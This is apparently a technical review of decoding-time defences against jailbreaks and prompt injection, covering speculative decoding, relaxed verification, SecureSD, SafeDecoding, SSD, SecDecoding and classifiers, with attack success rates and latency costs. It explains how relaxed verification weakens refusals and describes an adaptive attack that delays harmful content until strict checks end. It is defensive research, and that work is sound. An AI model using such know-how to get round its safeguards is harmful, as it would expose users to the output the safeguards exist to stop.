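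Zhang and colleagues also claim that safety degrades earlier than quality. Attack resistance often starts to fall when the system accepts about 30 percent of drafted tokens, while for several rules quality holds until about 70 percent. This comparison is not quite fair, because the same acceptance rate can require different amounts of relaxation. On a mathematics problem, the two models agree so often that a high acceptance rate may need hardly any relaxation. On a jailbreak prompt, where one model tends to comply and the other to refuse, reaching the same rate means keeping many tokens that exact verification would reject. An operator normally sets one threshold for all traffic, so results at the same threshold are more useful than results at the same acceptance rate.

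The results for larger target models are the best reason to doubt a general rule. With the same small draft models, average retention was as follows:

| Test | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.727 | 0.571 |
| Prompt injections | 0.652 | 0.512 |
| HumanEval | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| GSM8K | 0.820 | 0.791 |

Programming performance fell as much as safety here, and only performance on the GSM8K mathematics problems held up, which may be because they are too easy to show the damage. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* reports that SpecCascade's accuracy was 0.38 points below the proper baseline on GSM8K but 6.67 points below it on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Relaxed verification clearly harms safety in ways that easy quality tests miss. It is still unclear whether it harms safety more than it harms performance on demanding tasks in general.

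The study also doesn't cover the relaxed modes that SGLang and NVIDIA offer, so its figures can't tell an operator how risky those are.

### Why the first tokens would matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the damage with two quantities for each position t in the answer. One of these, D(t), is how far the relaxed rule shifts the token probabilities at that position, measured by total variation distance. In the LossySD example, compliance rises from 0.10 to 0.28, so D is 0.18.

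I(t) measures how much the final score depends on the token at position t. Each possible token there has an expected score when the target model writes the rest of the answer, and I(t) is the highest of these scores minus the lowest. If a compliant first token always led to a harmful answer and a refusing one never did, I(1) would be 1. For a mathematics answer, which can start in many equally good ways, I(1) might be close to 0.

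They then prove that the average score can change by at most

D(1) × I(1) + D(2) × I(2) + … + D(T) × I(T)

for an answer of T tokens. The proof switches from exact to relaxed verification one position at a time. Each switch can change the average score by at most D(t) × I(t), and adding up the switches gives the limit. In the example, the first token alone could raise the attack success rate by up to 18 points.

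An upper limit doesn't show that the damage happens. For a long answer, the sum can also exceed 1, which makes the limit uninformative because scores only run from 0 to 1. So the argument rests mainly on measurements. To estimate I(t), the team took the target model's most likely tokens at a given position, had the model finish the answer several times from each, and graded the results. On the attack tests, I(t) was high for the first few tokens and low afterwards. On the quality tests, it was spread more evenly. D(t) was also largest near the start. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer.

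### SecureSD: strict at the start, relaxed afterwards

If most of the danger is in the first few tokens, a system could verify those exactly and relax verification for the rest. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in SecureSD, which can be added to any relaxed verification rule. The operator chooses a weight η for each position in the answer, between 0 (exact) and 1 (fully relaxed).

1. The draft model proposes tokens and the target model scores them in one pass, as usual.
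2. For each token, the system calculates both acceptance probabilities and combines them as (1 − η) × exact + η × relaxed.
3. If it rejects a token, it draws the replacement from the same mixture of the exact and relaxed replacement distributions.
4. If it keeps every drafted token, it draws the extra token from a similar mixture.

In the LossySD example, η = 0 returns the chance of complying to 0.10, and η = 0.5 gives 0.19. The default version sets η to 0 for the first L tokens of the answer and to 1 after that, with L = 1. Since an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, checking a handful of them strictly should barely slow decoding.

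The next table shows average attack success rates over the six rules, again converted from retention rates.

| Attack | Models | Exact | Relaxed | SecureSD, L = 1 | SecureSD, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Qwen3 | 9.2% | 25.8% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3 | 15.9% | 34.3% | 30.9% | 8.3% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3 | 24.7% | 41.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
| Prompt injection | Llama 3 | 18.3% | 35.9% | 28.2% | 25.1% |

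One strictly verified token was enough for jailbreaks on Qwen, but it achieved very little on Llama, which needed four. Zhang and colleagues found that the Llama models' probabilities stay shifted for longer. The wording of refusals may also contribute. If a refusal opens with "I can't", the first token is "I", which could also begin a compliant answer. Prompt injections were harder to fix, and on Llama, SecureSD fell short of exact verification even with L = 8.

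Quality scores hardly changed, and neither did speed for L up to 4. At L = 8, the average speedup on jailbreak prompts dropped by about 0.05. Changing η gradually instead of all at once gave similar protection but slowed decoding more. The benefit was similar at temperatures from 0 to 1 and with drafts of three to eight tokens, as one would expect from a rule that counts positions from the start of the answer.

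### How far the headline claims hold

SecureSD reduces attack success rates by up to 92.4 percent while keeping 99.8 percent of the speedup, according to the paper's introduction. The average reductions in the paper's table are smaller. With the default setting, they are 73 percent for jailbreaks on Qwen, 10 percent for jailbreaks on Llama, and 21 to 22 percent for prompt injections. With L = 4, they range from 30 to 77 percent. The 99.8 percent is also an average, and with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen target, SecureSD lowered the speedup on jailbreak prompts from 1.99x to 1.75x.

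At least one of the reported gains can't be right as it stands. For SpecCascade under jailbreak attacks on Qwen, the paper reports a retention rate of 0.566 and an improvement of 0.598. These add up to 1.164, which would mean resisting 101 percent of the attacks. Unless the two averages cover different settings, one of them is wrong. The 0.598 improvement is also the largest in the study, so it inflates the Qwen average.

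An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part of an answer until the strict checks have ended. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections and L = 12. SecureSD raised the share of attacks resisted from 41.5 to 60.5 percent for Qwen and from 36 to 55 percent for Llama, within about 3 points of the target models' own rates. The researchers think a safe opening makes the draft and target models disagree more later on, so even the relaxed rule rejects more of the draft. The test covered only one type of attack, and the strict stretch was much longer than the default.

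The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, though its reviewers called the security guarantees and these tests "a good first step, but overall limited". Zhang and colleagues replied that SecureSD is only meant to undo the harm that relaxed verification adds, not to fix weaknesses the target model already has, and agreed that it needs testing against a wider range of attacks. The code and the jailbreak prompts are public, but the study came out only this month and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

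For operators who use relaxed verification anyway, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing L with a small set of test prompts, or using a fairly large value if they have none. They also recommend testing safety before deployment and capping the acceptance rate at a level that keeps any loss of safety tolerable.

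## How much time do decoding-time defences add?

Some decoding-time defences add almost nothing to generation time, while others more than double it. The added time depends mainly on how often a defence runs a large model on top of the normal decoding loop. Published figures are hard to compare because defences also change how long the answers are, and researchers have timed different things.

### What each kind of defence adds

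Ordinary decoding needs one pass of the target model per token, so counting the extra passes a defence needs gives a rough estimate of the time it adds. The table also includes defences that work on the prompt or the finished answer, because researchers often compare them with decoding-time defences.

| What the defence adds | Rough extra cost for N tokens | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second model at every token | N passes of the second model | A smaller second model |
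| A second model for the first few tokens | One reading of the prompt, plus one pass per protected token | Longer answers, which spread the cost |
| Extra whole generations | Up to N passes for each extra answer | Stopping the extra answers early |
| A separate classifier | One pass over the text, or one small pass per token | A smaller classifier |
| A longer prompt | No extra passes, but more text to read | Storing the processed text for reuse |

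A second model as large as the target doubles the generation time if the two run one after the other. A helper model that needs a tenth of the target's time adds about 10 percent. If the second model runs at the same time on its own processor, the user may notice little delay, but the operator has to pay for that processor.

### How SafeDecoding works

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) observes that even when a jailbreak succeeds, words that would begin a refusal are still among the model's likely candidates. "Sure" may be the most probable first word, but "Sorry" is not far down the list. A defence can therefore make a refusal more probable by boosting words that are already on the list.

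To identify which tokens to make more likely, they trained a safety-tuned copy of the model, the "expert". The original model answered 36 harmful requests twice each, and GPT-4 picked out the clear refusals. They fine-tuned the copy on these refusals, 72 at most, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuning took less than a minute.

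The system then generates an answer as follows.

1. The original model and the expert both read the prompt and rank the possible next tokens.
2. The system goes down both rankings until they have at least five tokens in common. It can choose only from these shared tokens.
3. Each shared token gets the score P + w(P′ − P), where P is its probability under the original model, P′ is its probability under the expert, and w is a weight, set to 3.
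4. The system rescales the scores to add up to 1 and picks a token.
5. After two tokens the expert stops, and the original model writes the rest alone.

Suppose a jailbreak has raised the original model's probability of complying to 0.7, while the expert's is 0.5. Complying then scores 0.7 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.1, and refusing scores 0.9. The combined system is much more likely to refuse than the expert alone, because a weight above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two models. If they disagree more strongly, the formula gives a negative number, which the software has to replace with zero or a number close to it.

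The same exaggeration could cause refusals of harmless requests, since the expert is overcautious. The expert alone scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, while the original Vicuna model scored 6.70 and SafeDecoding scored 6.63. Restricting the choice to shared tokens probably helps, because the original model may rank a refusal too low to be included when the request is harmless.

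Xu and colleagues tested five models with about 7 billion parameters against six jailbreak attacks. The table shows the plain average over the six.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| Guanaco | 84.5% | 9.3% |
| Falcon | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Dolphin | 92.3% | 56.2% |

The method amplifies a model's tendency to refuse, which is weaker in Dolphin because it is an "uncensored" model. The models all date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models or attacks. The judge was also lenient, as it counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as safe. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied. One attack against Guanaco had a success rate of only 2 percent, yet GPT-4 gave the answers an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5.

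SafeDecoding was much less effective on a model that also accepts images. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 6 to 8 percent on one benchmark and from 14 to 31 percent on another.

### Why measurements of SafeDecoding's cost disagree

Xu and colleagues measured the average token generation time ratio (ATGR), the time per token with the defence divided by the time without it. SafeDecoding's ratio was 1.03 on Llama 2 and 1.07 on Vicuna. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found similar values, from 1.02 to 1.07, in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. *SafeSpec*, however, lists SafeDecoding at 0.82x speed on Qwen3-32B and 0.78x on the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. If those speeds are relative to the undefended model, generation took 22 and 28 percent longer.

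The low figures fit the design, since two extra passes add about 2 percent to the time for a 100-token answer and 7 percent for a 30-token one. They would add 22 percent only if the answer were nine tokens long, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 usually write far more. Running the expert at every token, in turn with the original model, would have cut the speed to around 0.5x. Neither version of the method explains a speed of about 0.8x.

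One possible cause is that the expert also has to process the prompt. If processing a long jailbreak prompt takes as long as generating 10 tokens, and the answer is a 50-token refusal, processing the prompt a second time adds 17 percent to the total time. The percentage would be smaller for longer answers.

The added time may also depend on the software. An operator can merge the LoRA weights into a second full copy of the model, but a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so two copies need 280. Keeping the LoRA weights separate avoids the second copy but adds a little work to every pass that uses them. A research implementation might also bypass some of the optimisations in standard serving software.

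The *SafeSpec* experiments might also have protected more than two tokens. On a reasoning model, the default setting would affect only the start of the "thinking" phase. Protecting about a fifth of all tokens would produce roughly the slowdown that *SafeSpec* reports.

Finally, the studies may have timed different things. Long and colleagues timed whole answers to 50 harmless and 50 harmful requests. SafeDecoding took 7 percent longer than no defence on the harmless requests but 5 percent less time on the harmful ones, where refusals tend to be short. A model with ordinary safety fine-tuning took 22 percent longer on the harmless requests, even though fine-tuning should add no passes. Flipping the input image upside down made answers take 17 percent longer. Longer answers or random variation between runs could explain the last two increases. If *SafeSpec* also timed whole answers, a similar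 effect could account for much of its slowdown.

It isn't clear from the published figures which explanation is right. The original measurement was also small. Xu and colleagues used ten prompts per attack and 20 harmless ones, so attacks made up most of the sample. Long and colleagues' results on harmless prompts are a better guide for an operator whose users mostly send ordinary requests. The defence added 7 percent to the time for those prompts, which is close to the original estimate.

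### What other defences cost

Backtranslation checks the finished answer, which requires extra full generations. The target model first answers the request. A language model then reads only that answer and guesses what the user asked for, which tends to reveal a harmful aim that the original prompt disguised. The system gives the guessed request to the target model, and if the model refuses it, the system refuses the original request too.

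In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the running time of backtranslation with that of SmoothLLM, which answers several randomly altered copies of the prompt, and paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the prompt first. They ran Vicuna-13B on a single A6000 GPU and limited each answer to 300 tokens.

| Defence | Time, harmless prompts | Time, attack prompts | Attacks stopped |
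|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 s | 53.8 s | 8% |
| Paraphrasing | 45.4 s | 31.7 s | 84% |
| Backtranslation | 86.9 s | 78.2 s | 98% |
| Backtranslation, stopped early | 49.9 s | 61.7 s | 96% |
| SmoothLLM | 128.1 s | 88.2 s | 92% |

Full backtranslation added 109 percent to the time on harmless prompts. The early-stopping version added only 20 percent and stopped nearly as many attacks. It generates just the first 20 tokens of the second answer, which is usually enough to tell whether that answer is a refusal.

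The measured slowdown from paraphrasing depends heavily on the method of measurement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing added 9 percent to the time for harmless prompts, but Xu and colleagues measured a per-token time ratio of 1.80 on Vicuna and 2.15 on Llama 2. Both teams used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase. Paraphrasing takes a certain amount of time however long the answer is, so it adds a lot to the time per token when the answers are short refusals. On attack prompts, Wang and colleagues' system was faster with paraphrasing than with no defence, probably because it wrote less.

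Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *IMMUNE*, compared three defences for models that accept both images and text. AdaShield adds a safety instruction to the prompt. CoCA adjusts the token probabilities and needs two passes instead of the usual one. Immune, the team's own method, uses a separate safety model to score ten candidates for each token. The table gives the time per answer with each defence as a multiple of the time without a defence.

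| Model | AdaShield | CoCA | Immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.03 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 1.01 | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-VL | 1.05 | 3.89 | 2.39 |

CoCA slows the two LLaVA models by as much as one would expect from doubling the passes. It took almost four times as long on Qwen-VL, which the second pass alone can't explain, so longer answers or a slow implementation probably contributed. Immune appears to add surprisingly little time on the LLaVA models, given that its safety model has 8 billion parameters, slightly more than the models it protects. Shorter answers may hide some of the added time.

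CoCA was slower than AdaShield but stopped fewer attacks. The average ASR was 52.6 percent without a defence, 35.0 with CoCA, 24.6 with AdaShield and 11.5 with Immune. AdaShield was by far the fastest of the three, but it lowered the models' usefulness score from 34.1 to 27.3, while Immune lowered it only to 33.8.

Code generation involves a similar choice, because models can write software with security holes. CoSec runs a smaller, security-trained model alongside the main one, a method called co-decoding. Based on the pass count, the smaller model should add far less time than CoCA's second pass. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that CoSec raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 61.9 to 64.1 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 69.6 to 63.1 percent.

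Huang and colleagues' alternative, DeepGuard, retrains the model and adjusts its token scores during generation. It analyses the prompt once, calculates a fixed bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary, and adds these values to the scores at each step. The researchers describe the overhead as negligible, which is plausible because no second model runs during generation.

### Classifiers that run beside the model

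Commercial services often use separate classifiers instead of changing the token probabilities. Anthropic has published overhead figures for two generations of its system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The second classifier predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can show the text as it is generated and stop partway.

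In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, saves compute by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a second classifier that uses more compute. The system also uses linear probes, simple formulas that look for signs of danger in the target model's internal activations. The model calculates these activations anyway, so reading them adds very little compute. The researchers report a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic and a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with running the new second-stage classifier on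 everything. Because this baseline is not the 2025 system, dividing the earlier 23.7 percent by 40 does not give the new system's overhead.

A defence that uses extra compute may add little waiting time. For example, a classifier on its own processor can check the text while the target model continues writing, though the operator pays for the extra hardware.

A user may notice a delay before the first token more than a slightly slower answer. A prompt classifier causes such a delay if generation has to wait for its result. Checks on the finished answer cause a longer one. Backtranslation with early stopping adds only 20 percent to the total time, but the user sees nothing until the check is complete, which took 50 seconds on average in Wang and colleagues' test. With an output classifier that works token by token, text can start to appear almost immediately.

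A defence can also reduce throughput, the total number of tokens a server produces per second across all users. A second model on the same processor takes up memory that could hold other users' conversations, and it competes for arithmetic capacity. Testing with one request at a time may not reveal any of this loss. Speculative decoding also depends on spare arithmetic capacity, so a classifier that doesn't seem to slow a lightly used server may do so once speculation is switched on.

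### Why speculative decoding can make a cheap defence expensive

Changing the target model's probabilities can lower the acceptance rate and slow decoding. In the SafeDecoding example, the defence lowered the probability of complying from 0.7 to 0.1. If the draft model complies with probability 0.8, the chance of accepting its first token falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The slowdown is small for a long answer because SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens, which affects at most the first round or two of drafting.

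A defence that acts on every token can slow speculative decoding more, even if it needs no extra passes. If a fixed adjustment like DeepGuard's lowered the average acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.7, the speedup would fall from 2.80 to 2.31 in the setting of the earlier speedup table. The defence would add almost no time to ordinary decoding but make speculative decoding take 21 percent longer. An operator might recover some of the lost speed by adding the same adjustment to the draft model's scores, if both models use the same vocabulary.

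The combination is worse when the defence also runs a second large model throughout. That model can check all the drafted tokens in one pass, as the target does, so a round would take 2.2 target runs instead of 1.2. If the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8, the speedup would be 1.53. If it fell to 0.5, the speedup would be 0.88, which is slower than ordinary decoding with no defence. At that lower rate, a defence that doubles the time of ordinary decoding would more than triple the time of speculative decoding.

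Classifiers that only read the text don't change the rate at which speculative decoding accepts draft tokens, but any fixed delay they add becomes a larger share of the total time when generation is faster. A check that adds 10 percent to the time of ordinary generation adds 28 percent when speculative decoding makes generation 2.8 times as fast.

A defence can also raise the acceptance rate by moving the target model's probabilities towards those of the draft model, which is why Wang, Zhu and Cheng use a small, safety-trained model for both drafting and defence.

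## Can a small, safer draft model make a large model both safer and faster?

A small draft model with better safety training can make a large model both safer and faster, but the large model loses some of its ability. Relaxed verification reduced safety by pulling the output towards a less safe draft model, so the same pull can improve safety if the draft model is safer than the target. Two methods, SSD and SecDecoding, build on this idea, but neither paper includes the comparison needed to show how much the added safety slows decoding.

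### Mixing the two models

*Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out that exact verification already accepts a single drafted token as often as any rule can without changing the output. To accept more, a system has to aim for a different distribution. The simplest choice is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

q′(x) = (1 − w) × q(x) + w × p(x)

Here q is the target model's probability, p is the draft model's, and the weight w runs from 0 to 1. SafeDecoding's score has the same form, but with a weight of 3. The system then applies the exact rule with q′ in place of q. This takes almost no extra computation, because ordinary verification already uses both sets of probabilities.

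*DIVERSED* (2026), which uses such a mixture purely for speed, proves that the output follows q′ exactly and that the acceptance rate goes up. The size of the increase follows from subtracting p(x) from both sides of the formula:

q′(x) − p(x) = (1 − w) × (q(x) − p(x))

For every token, the gap between the draft's probability and the probability it has to match is multiplied by 1 − w, so the total variation distance is too. Since the acceptance rate is 1 minus this distance, a rate of A under exact verification becomes 1 − (1 − w)(1 − A). For example, if A is 0.60 and w is 0.3, the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.28 and the acceptance rate rises to 0.72. In the setting of the earlier speedup table, that would raise the speedup from 1.92 to 2.40.

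Now suppose that a jailbreak has raised the target's probability of complying to 0.7, while a safety-trained draft model complies with probability 0.1.

| Weight w | Output complies | First token accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Safety and speed improve together, but quality falls. At w = 1 the system accepts every drafted token, so the user gets the small model's answers and running the large model only adds time. Smaller weights can also lower quality a lot. Suppose a mathematics answer has ten critical steps, and the target model gets each one right with probability 0.95 and the draft model with probability 0.5. The target alone gets all ten right 60 percent of the time. With w = 0.3, the probability falls to 0.815 per step and to only 13 percent for all ten.

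The formula leaves out two common features of real systems. Many defences choose only from a short list of tokens and reject any drafted token that isn't on it, whatever the weight. Many systems also use greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token. In the example above, greedy decoding always complies when w is below one third and always refuses when it is above, so a weight of 0.3 would give no protection. SSD uses both, so the formula explains why it can work but can't predict its results.

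### How SSD switches between safety and quality

Wang, Zhu and Cheng developed Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) after finding that no single weight gave them both safety and usefulness. SSD uses a low weight for requests that look harmless and a high weight for those that look dangerous.

The small model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with Qi and colleagues' method for "deep" safety alignment, which trains a model to return to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer. They left the large model unchanged. Fine-tuning the small model takes much less compute than fine-tuning the large one, and the same small model can work with several large models.

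SSD judges how dangerous a request is by the match ratio, the share of output tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the system accepted. The system calculates this ratio for every block of seven output tokens. The two models mostly agreed on mathematics questions, but TinyLlama tended to refuse harmful requests that the large model complied with, so the match ratio was lower for those requests. The difference was clearest near the start of the answer.

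Generation then works as follows.

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens, and the large model scores them in one pass.
2. At each position, the system builds a list of permitted tokens according to one of two schemes. In the Intersection scheme, the list contains tokens that both models rank highly. If it includes none of the large model's few favourites, the system uses the large model's own top ten instead. In the Union scheme, the list contains the top ten tokens of either model, so a refusal stays available even if the large model ranks it very low.
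3. The system scores the permitted tokens with the formula q + w(p − q) and picks the best one. For the Llama 2 models, w is 0.3 in Intersection and 0.8 in Union.
4. If the chosen token differs from the drafted one, the system outputs the chosen token and discards the rest of the draft.
5. After every seven tokens, the system compares the match ratio with a threshold. A low ratio leads to Union and a high one to Intersection.

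The threshold starts at 0.6, so the system needs at least five matches out of seven to count a block as harmless. It lowers the threshold by 0.1 whenever a check leaves the scheme unchanged, because the two models agree more as the answer gets longer. When the scheme changes, the system resets the threshold to 0.6.

Under these rules, SSD always starts in Intersection, so the strong safety scheme can't affect the first seven tokens, which usually determine whether the model refuses. If an answer stays in Intersection, the threshold reaches zero after six checks. After that, only a block with no matches can trigger Union, so SSD might miss an answer that turns harmful later.

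The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the schemes, with Intersection for a low match ratio and Union for a high one. This is probably a misprint, because the mathematics scores did not collapse. They presumably would have if the researchers had run the method that way, since most mathematics questions would have used Union, with 80 percent of the weight on a model that can hardly solve any of them. A reimplementation of SSD that followed the pseudocode literally would apply the safety scheme mainly to harmless requests, so it is still worth comparing the pseudocode with the released code.

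### What SSD achieved

The main test used 330 harmful instructions and started each answer with a fixed piece of harmful text, which the model had to continue. The table shows the results when this text was 20 tokens long, along with scores on two measures of quality, the GSM8K mathematics problems and Just-Eval. In Just-Eval, a language model rates answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as clarity and depth, and the table gives the average of the five.

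| Target model | ASR, none → SSD | GSM8K, none → SSD | Just-Eval, none → SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% → 5.8% | 15.9% → 13.7% | 4.41 → 4.36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% → 5.5% | 32.3% → 26.5% | 4.56 → 4.55 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% → 10.3% | 24.6% → 22.4% | 4.13 → 4.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% → 5.9% | 81.8% → 75.2% | 4.45 → 4.20 |

SSD prevented most of the harmful continuations on every model. SafeDecoding made almost no difference here (30.6 percent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama), which is unsurprising because it mainly strengthens the opening of a refusal. The paper's comparison of different weights may make the default setting look slightly better than it is, since it lists an ASR of 4.5 percent for Llama 2 7B, while the main results give 5.8 percent. The lower figure is identical to the one for a different defence, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

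Results on ordinary jailbreaks are more mixed. The Llama 2 models already resisted most of them. On Vicuna, SSD lowered the success rates of three attacks from 58–86% to 8–18%, but SafeDecoding lowered them to 0–4%. Each attack was tested on only 50 prompts.

SSD caused few additional refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B, the only model given this test, refused 20.0 percent of the prompts without a defence and 20.8 percent with SSD, as judged by a language model. That is two more refusals per 250 prompts. SafeDecoding raised the rate to 28.4 percent.

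The loss of quality depends on the test. Just-Eval scores hardly changed for the Llama 2 models, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng describe the models' usefulness as largely intact. Yet the 13-billion-parameter model lost 5.8 points on GSM8K, almost a fifth of its score. One would expect mixing to hurt mathematics more, because TinyLlama can easily write a fluent, friendly answer but not a chain of correct calculations. On Llama 3.1, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model replaced TinyLlama, both scores fell.

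According to the paper, the mathematics scores are ROUGE-1 scores, which count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. If so, an answer with a wrong result could still earn partial credit, and the true loss of accuracy might be larger or smaller than the measured loss.

Fine-tuning the large model directly reduced the ASR on Llama 3.1 to 1.5 percent but hurt mathematics more than SSD did, lowering the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 10.3. A drop that large suggests a poor training recipe rather than an unavoidable effect of safety training. For an operator who can't retrain the large model well, SSD still looks like the better option.

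### How much faster is SSD?

SSD generated tokens 1.09 times as fast as ordinary decoding without a defence on Vicuna, 1.12 times as fast on Llama 2 7B and 1.41 times as fast on Llama 2 13B. The corresponding average token generation time ratios were 0.92, 0.89 and 0.71.

The larger model probably gained more because a TinyLlama pass takes less time relative to one of its own, not because the two models agreed more often. If time per pass is proportional to parameter count, three TinyLlama passes add about 49 percent to the time of one pass of the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 25 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The measured speedups then imply about 1.7 and 1.8 output tokens per round, respectively, out of a maximum of three. These estimates are rough because they ignore software overhead.

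Vicuna's smaller gain also makes sense, because its Union weight of 2 is too large for the new distribution to be a simple mixture of the draft's and the target's. The distance between the draft and the new distribution is |1 − w| times the distance between the draft and the target, so at w = 2 the two distances are equal. Before the system deals with any negative scores, the acceptance rate therefore gets no benefit.

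The speed results don't include plain speculative decoding with the same models, so we can't tell how much time the safety features add. If TinyLlama without any defence had made the 13-billion-parameter model 1.8 times as fast, an operator already using that setup would find that SSD takes 28 percent longer. If plain speculative decoding had made the model only 1.3 times as fast, SSD would improve both speed and safety. The sample was also small and unlike normal traffic, with 30 attacks among its 50 prompts, and the paper gives no separate figure for harmless requests.

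### SecDecoding: steering with the difference between two small models

Mixing hurts quality because it brings in everything about the small model, including its poor mathematics. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to isolate the safety training by comparing two copies of a small model, one ordinary and one fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning takes only 36 harmful prompts and 18 harmless ones. They use the difference between the two copies' scores to adjust the large model's choices, so where the scores are the same, the large model's choice doesn't change.

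For each token, the system calculates

new logit = target logit + α × (expert logit − base logit)

The expert is the safety-trained copy and the base is the ordinary one. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds. Suppose the base refuses a request with probability 0.1 and the expert with probability 0.5, so the expert's odds of refusing are nine times as high. With α = 1, the adjustment would raise a target model's probability of refusing from 0.3 to 0.79. With α = 10, it would multiply the odds by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, making a refusal practically certain.

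The strength α varies during generation with how much the two small models disagree about a list of words typical of refusal or compliance, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "sure". Strong disagreement brings α close to its maximum of 10. A second factor halves α about every 14 tokens, so the system intervenes mainly near the start. Once α is nearly zero, the system returns to ordinary decoding.

SecDecoding reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across seven jailbreak attacks from 68 to 1 percent on Qwen2-7B, and from 90 to 12 percent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose safety training others had removed. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, the ASR was still between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the model.

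The judge may make these results look better than they are. It counted any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe, as did the judge in the original SafeDecoding tests, and SecDecoding makes those phrases more likely. The SecDecoding tests also cut answers off after 32 tokens.

SecDecoding barely changed Qwen2-7B's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, which was 64.0 percent without it and 64.3 percent with it. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score also stayed about the same, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 51.9 to 43.2 percent. Both tests were scored only on the model's first token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so they couldn't detect damage to longer reasoning.

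### Why the speed figures for SecDecoding conflict

Wang, Liu and colleagues report a speedup of up to 1.5× for SecDecoding. Xu and colleagues used it as a baseline in *SafeSpec* and found that it slowed generation by more than a third. The table shows speed relative to the same target model without a defence.

| Measured by | Target model | Speculative decoding | Prompts | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
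| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | Off | Attacks | 0.68x |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | On | Attacks | 1.51x |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Off | Attacks | 0.32x |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | On | Attacks | 1.00x |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Not stated | Maths and science | 0.61x |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Not stated | Maths and science | 0.57x |

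Without speculative decoding, SecDecoding runs the target model and both small models once for every token. Wang, Liu and colleagues add speculation by having the safety-trained copy of the small base model draft several tokens, which the target and the base model then score in parallel. With speculation, one of their two large models ran faster than its original speed, while the other only matched it.

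Xu and colleagues most likely measured SecDecoding without speculation. They attribute the slowdown to "parallel guiding" and don't mention turning on speculation for SecDecoding. Their other measurements support this reading, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 draft model on its own ran 6.42 times as fast as the target. Two extra passes of a model that size would reduce the speed to about 0.76x, and software overhead could explain the remaining drop to 0.61x.

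It is hard to get a speed as low as 0.61x with speculation on. Assuming four-token drafts, it would mean that the system accepted only about 8 percent of the tokens it checked. Plain speculative decoding with the same pair of models reached 1.38x, which implies an acceptance rate of about 58 percent. SecDecoding should barely change the target's probabilities on harmless mathematics problems, so such a large drop in acceptance is hard to explain. These estimates are based on total running times, which also depend on answer length.

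The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but the *SafeSpec* figures are not a fair test of the accelerated version. The 1.5x figure comes only from attack prompts, so it doesn't show what a normal user would experience. Neither Wang, Liu and colleagues nor the SSD paper included plain speculative decoding as a baseline.

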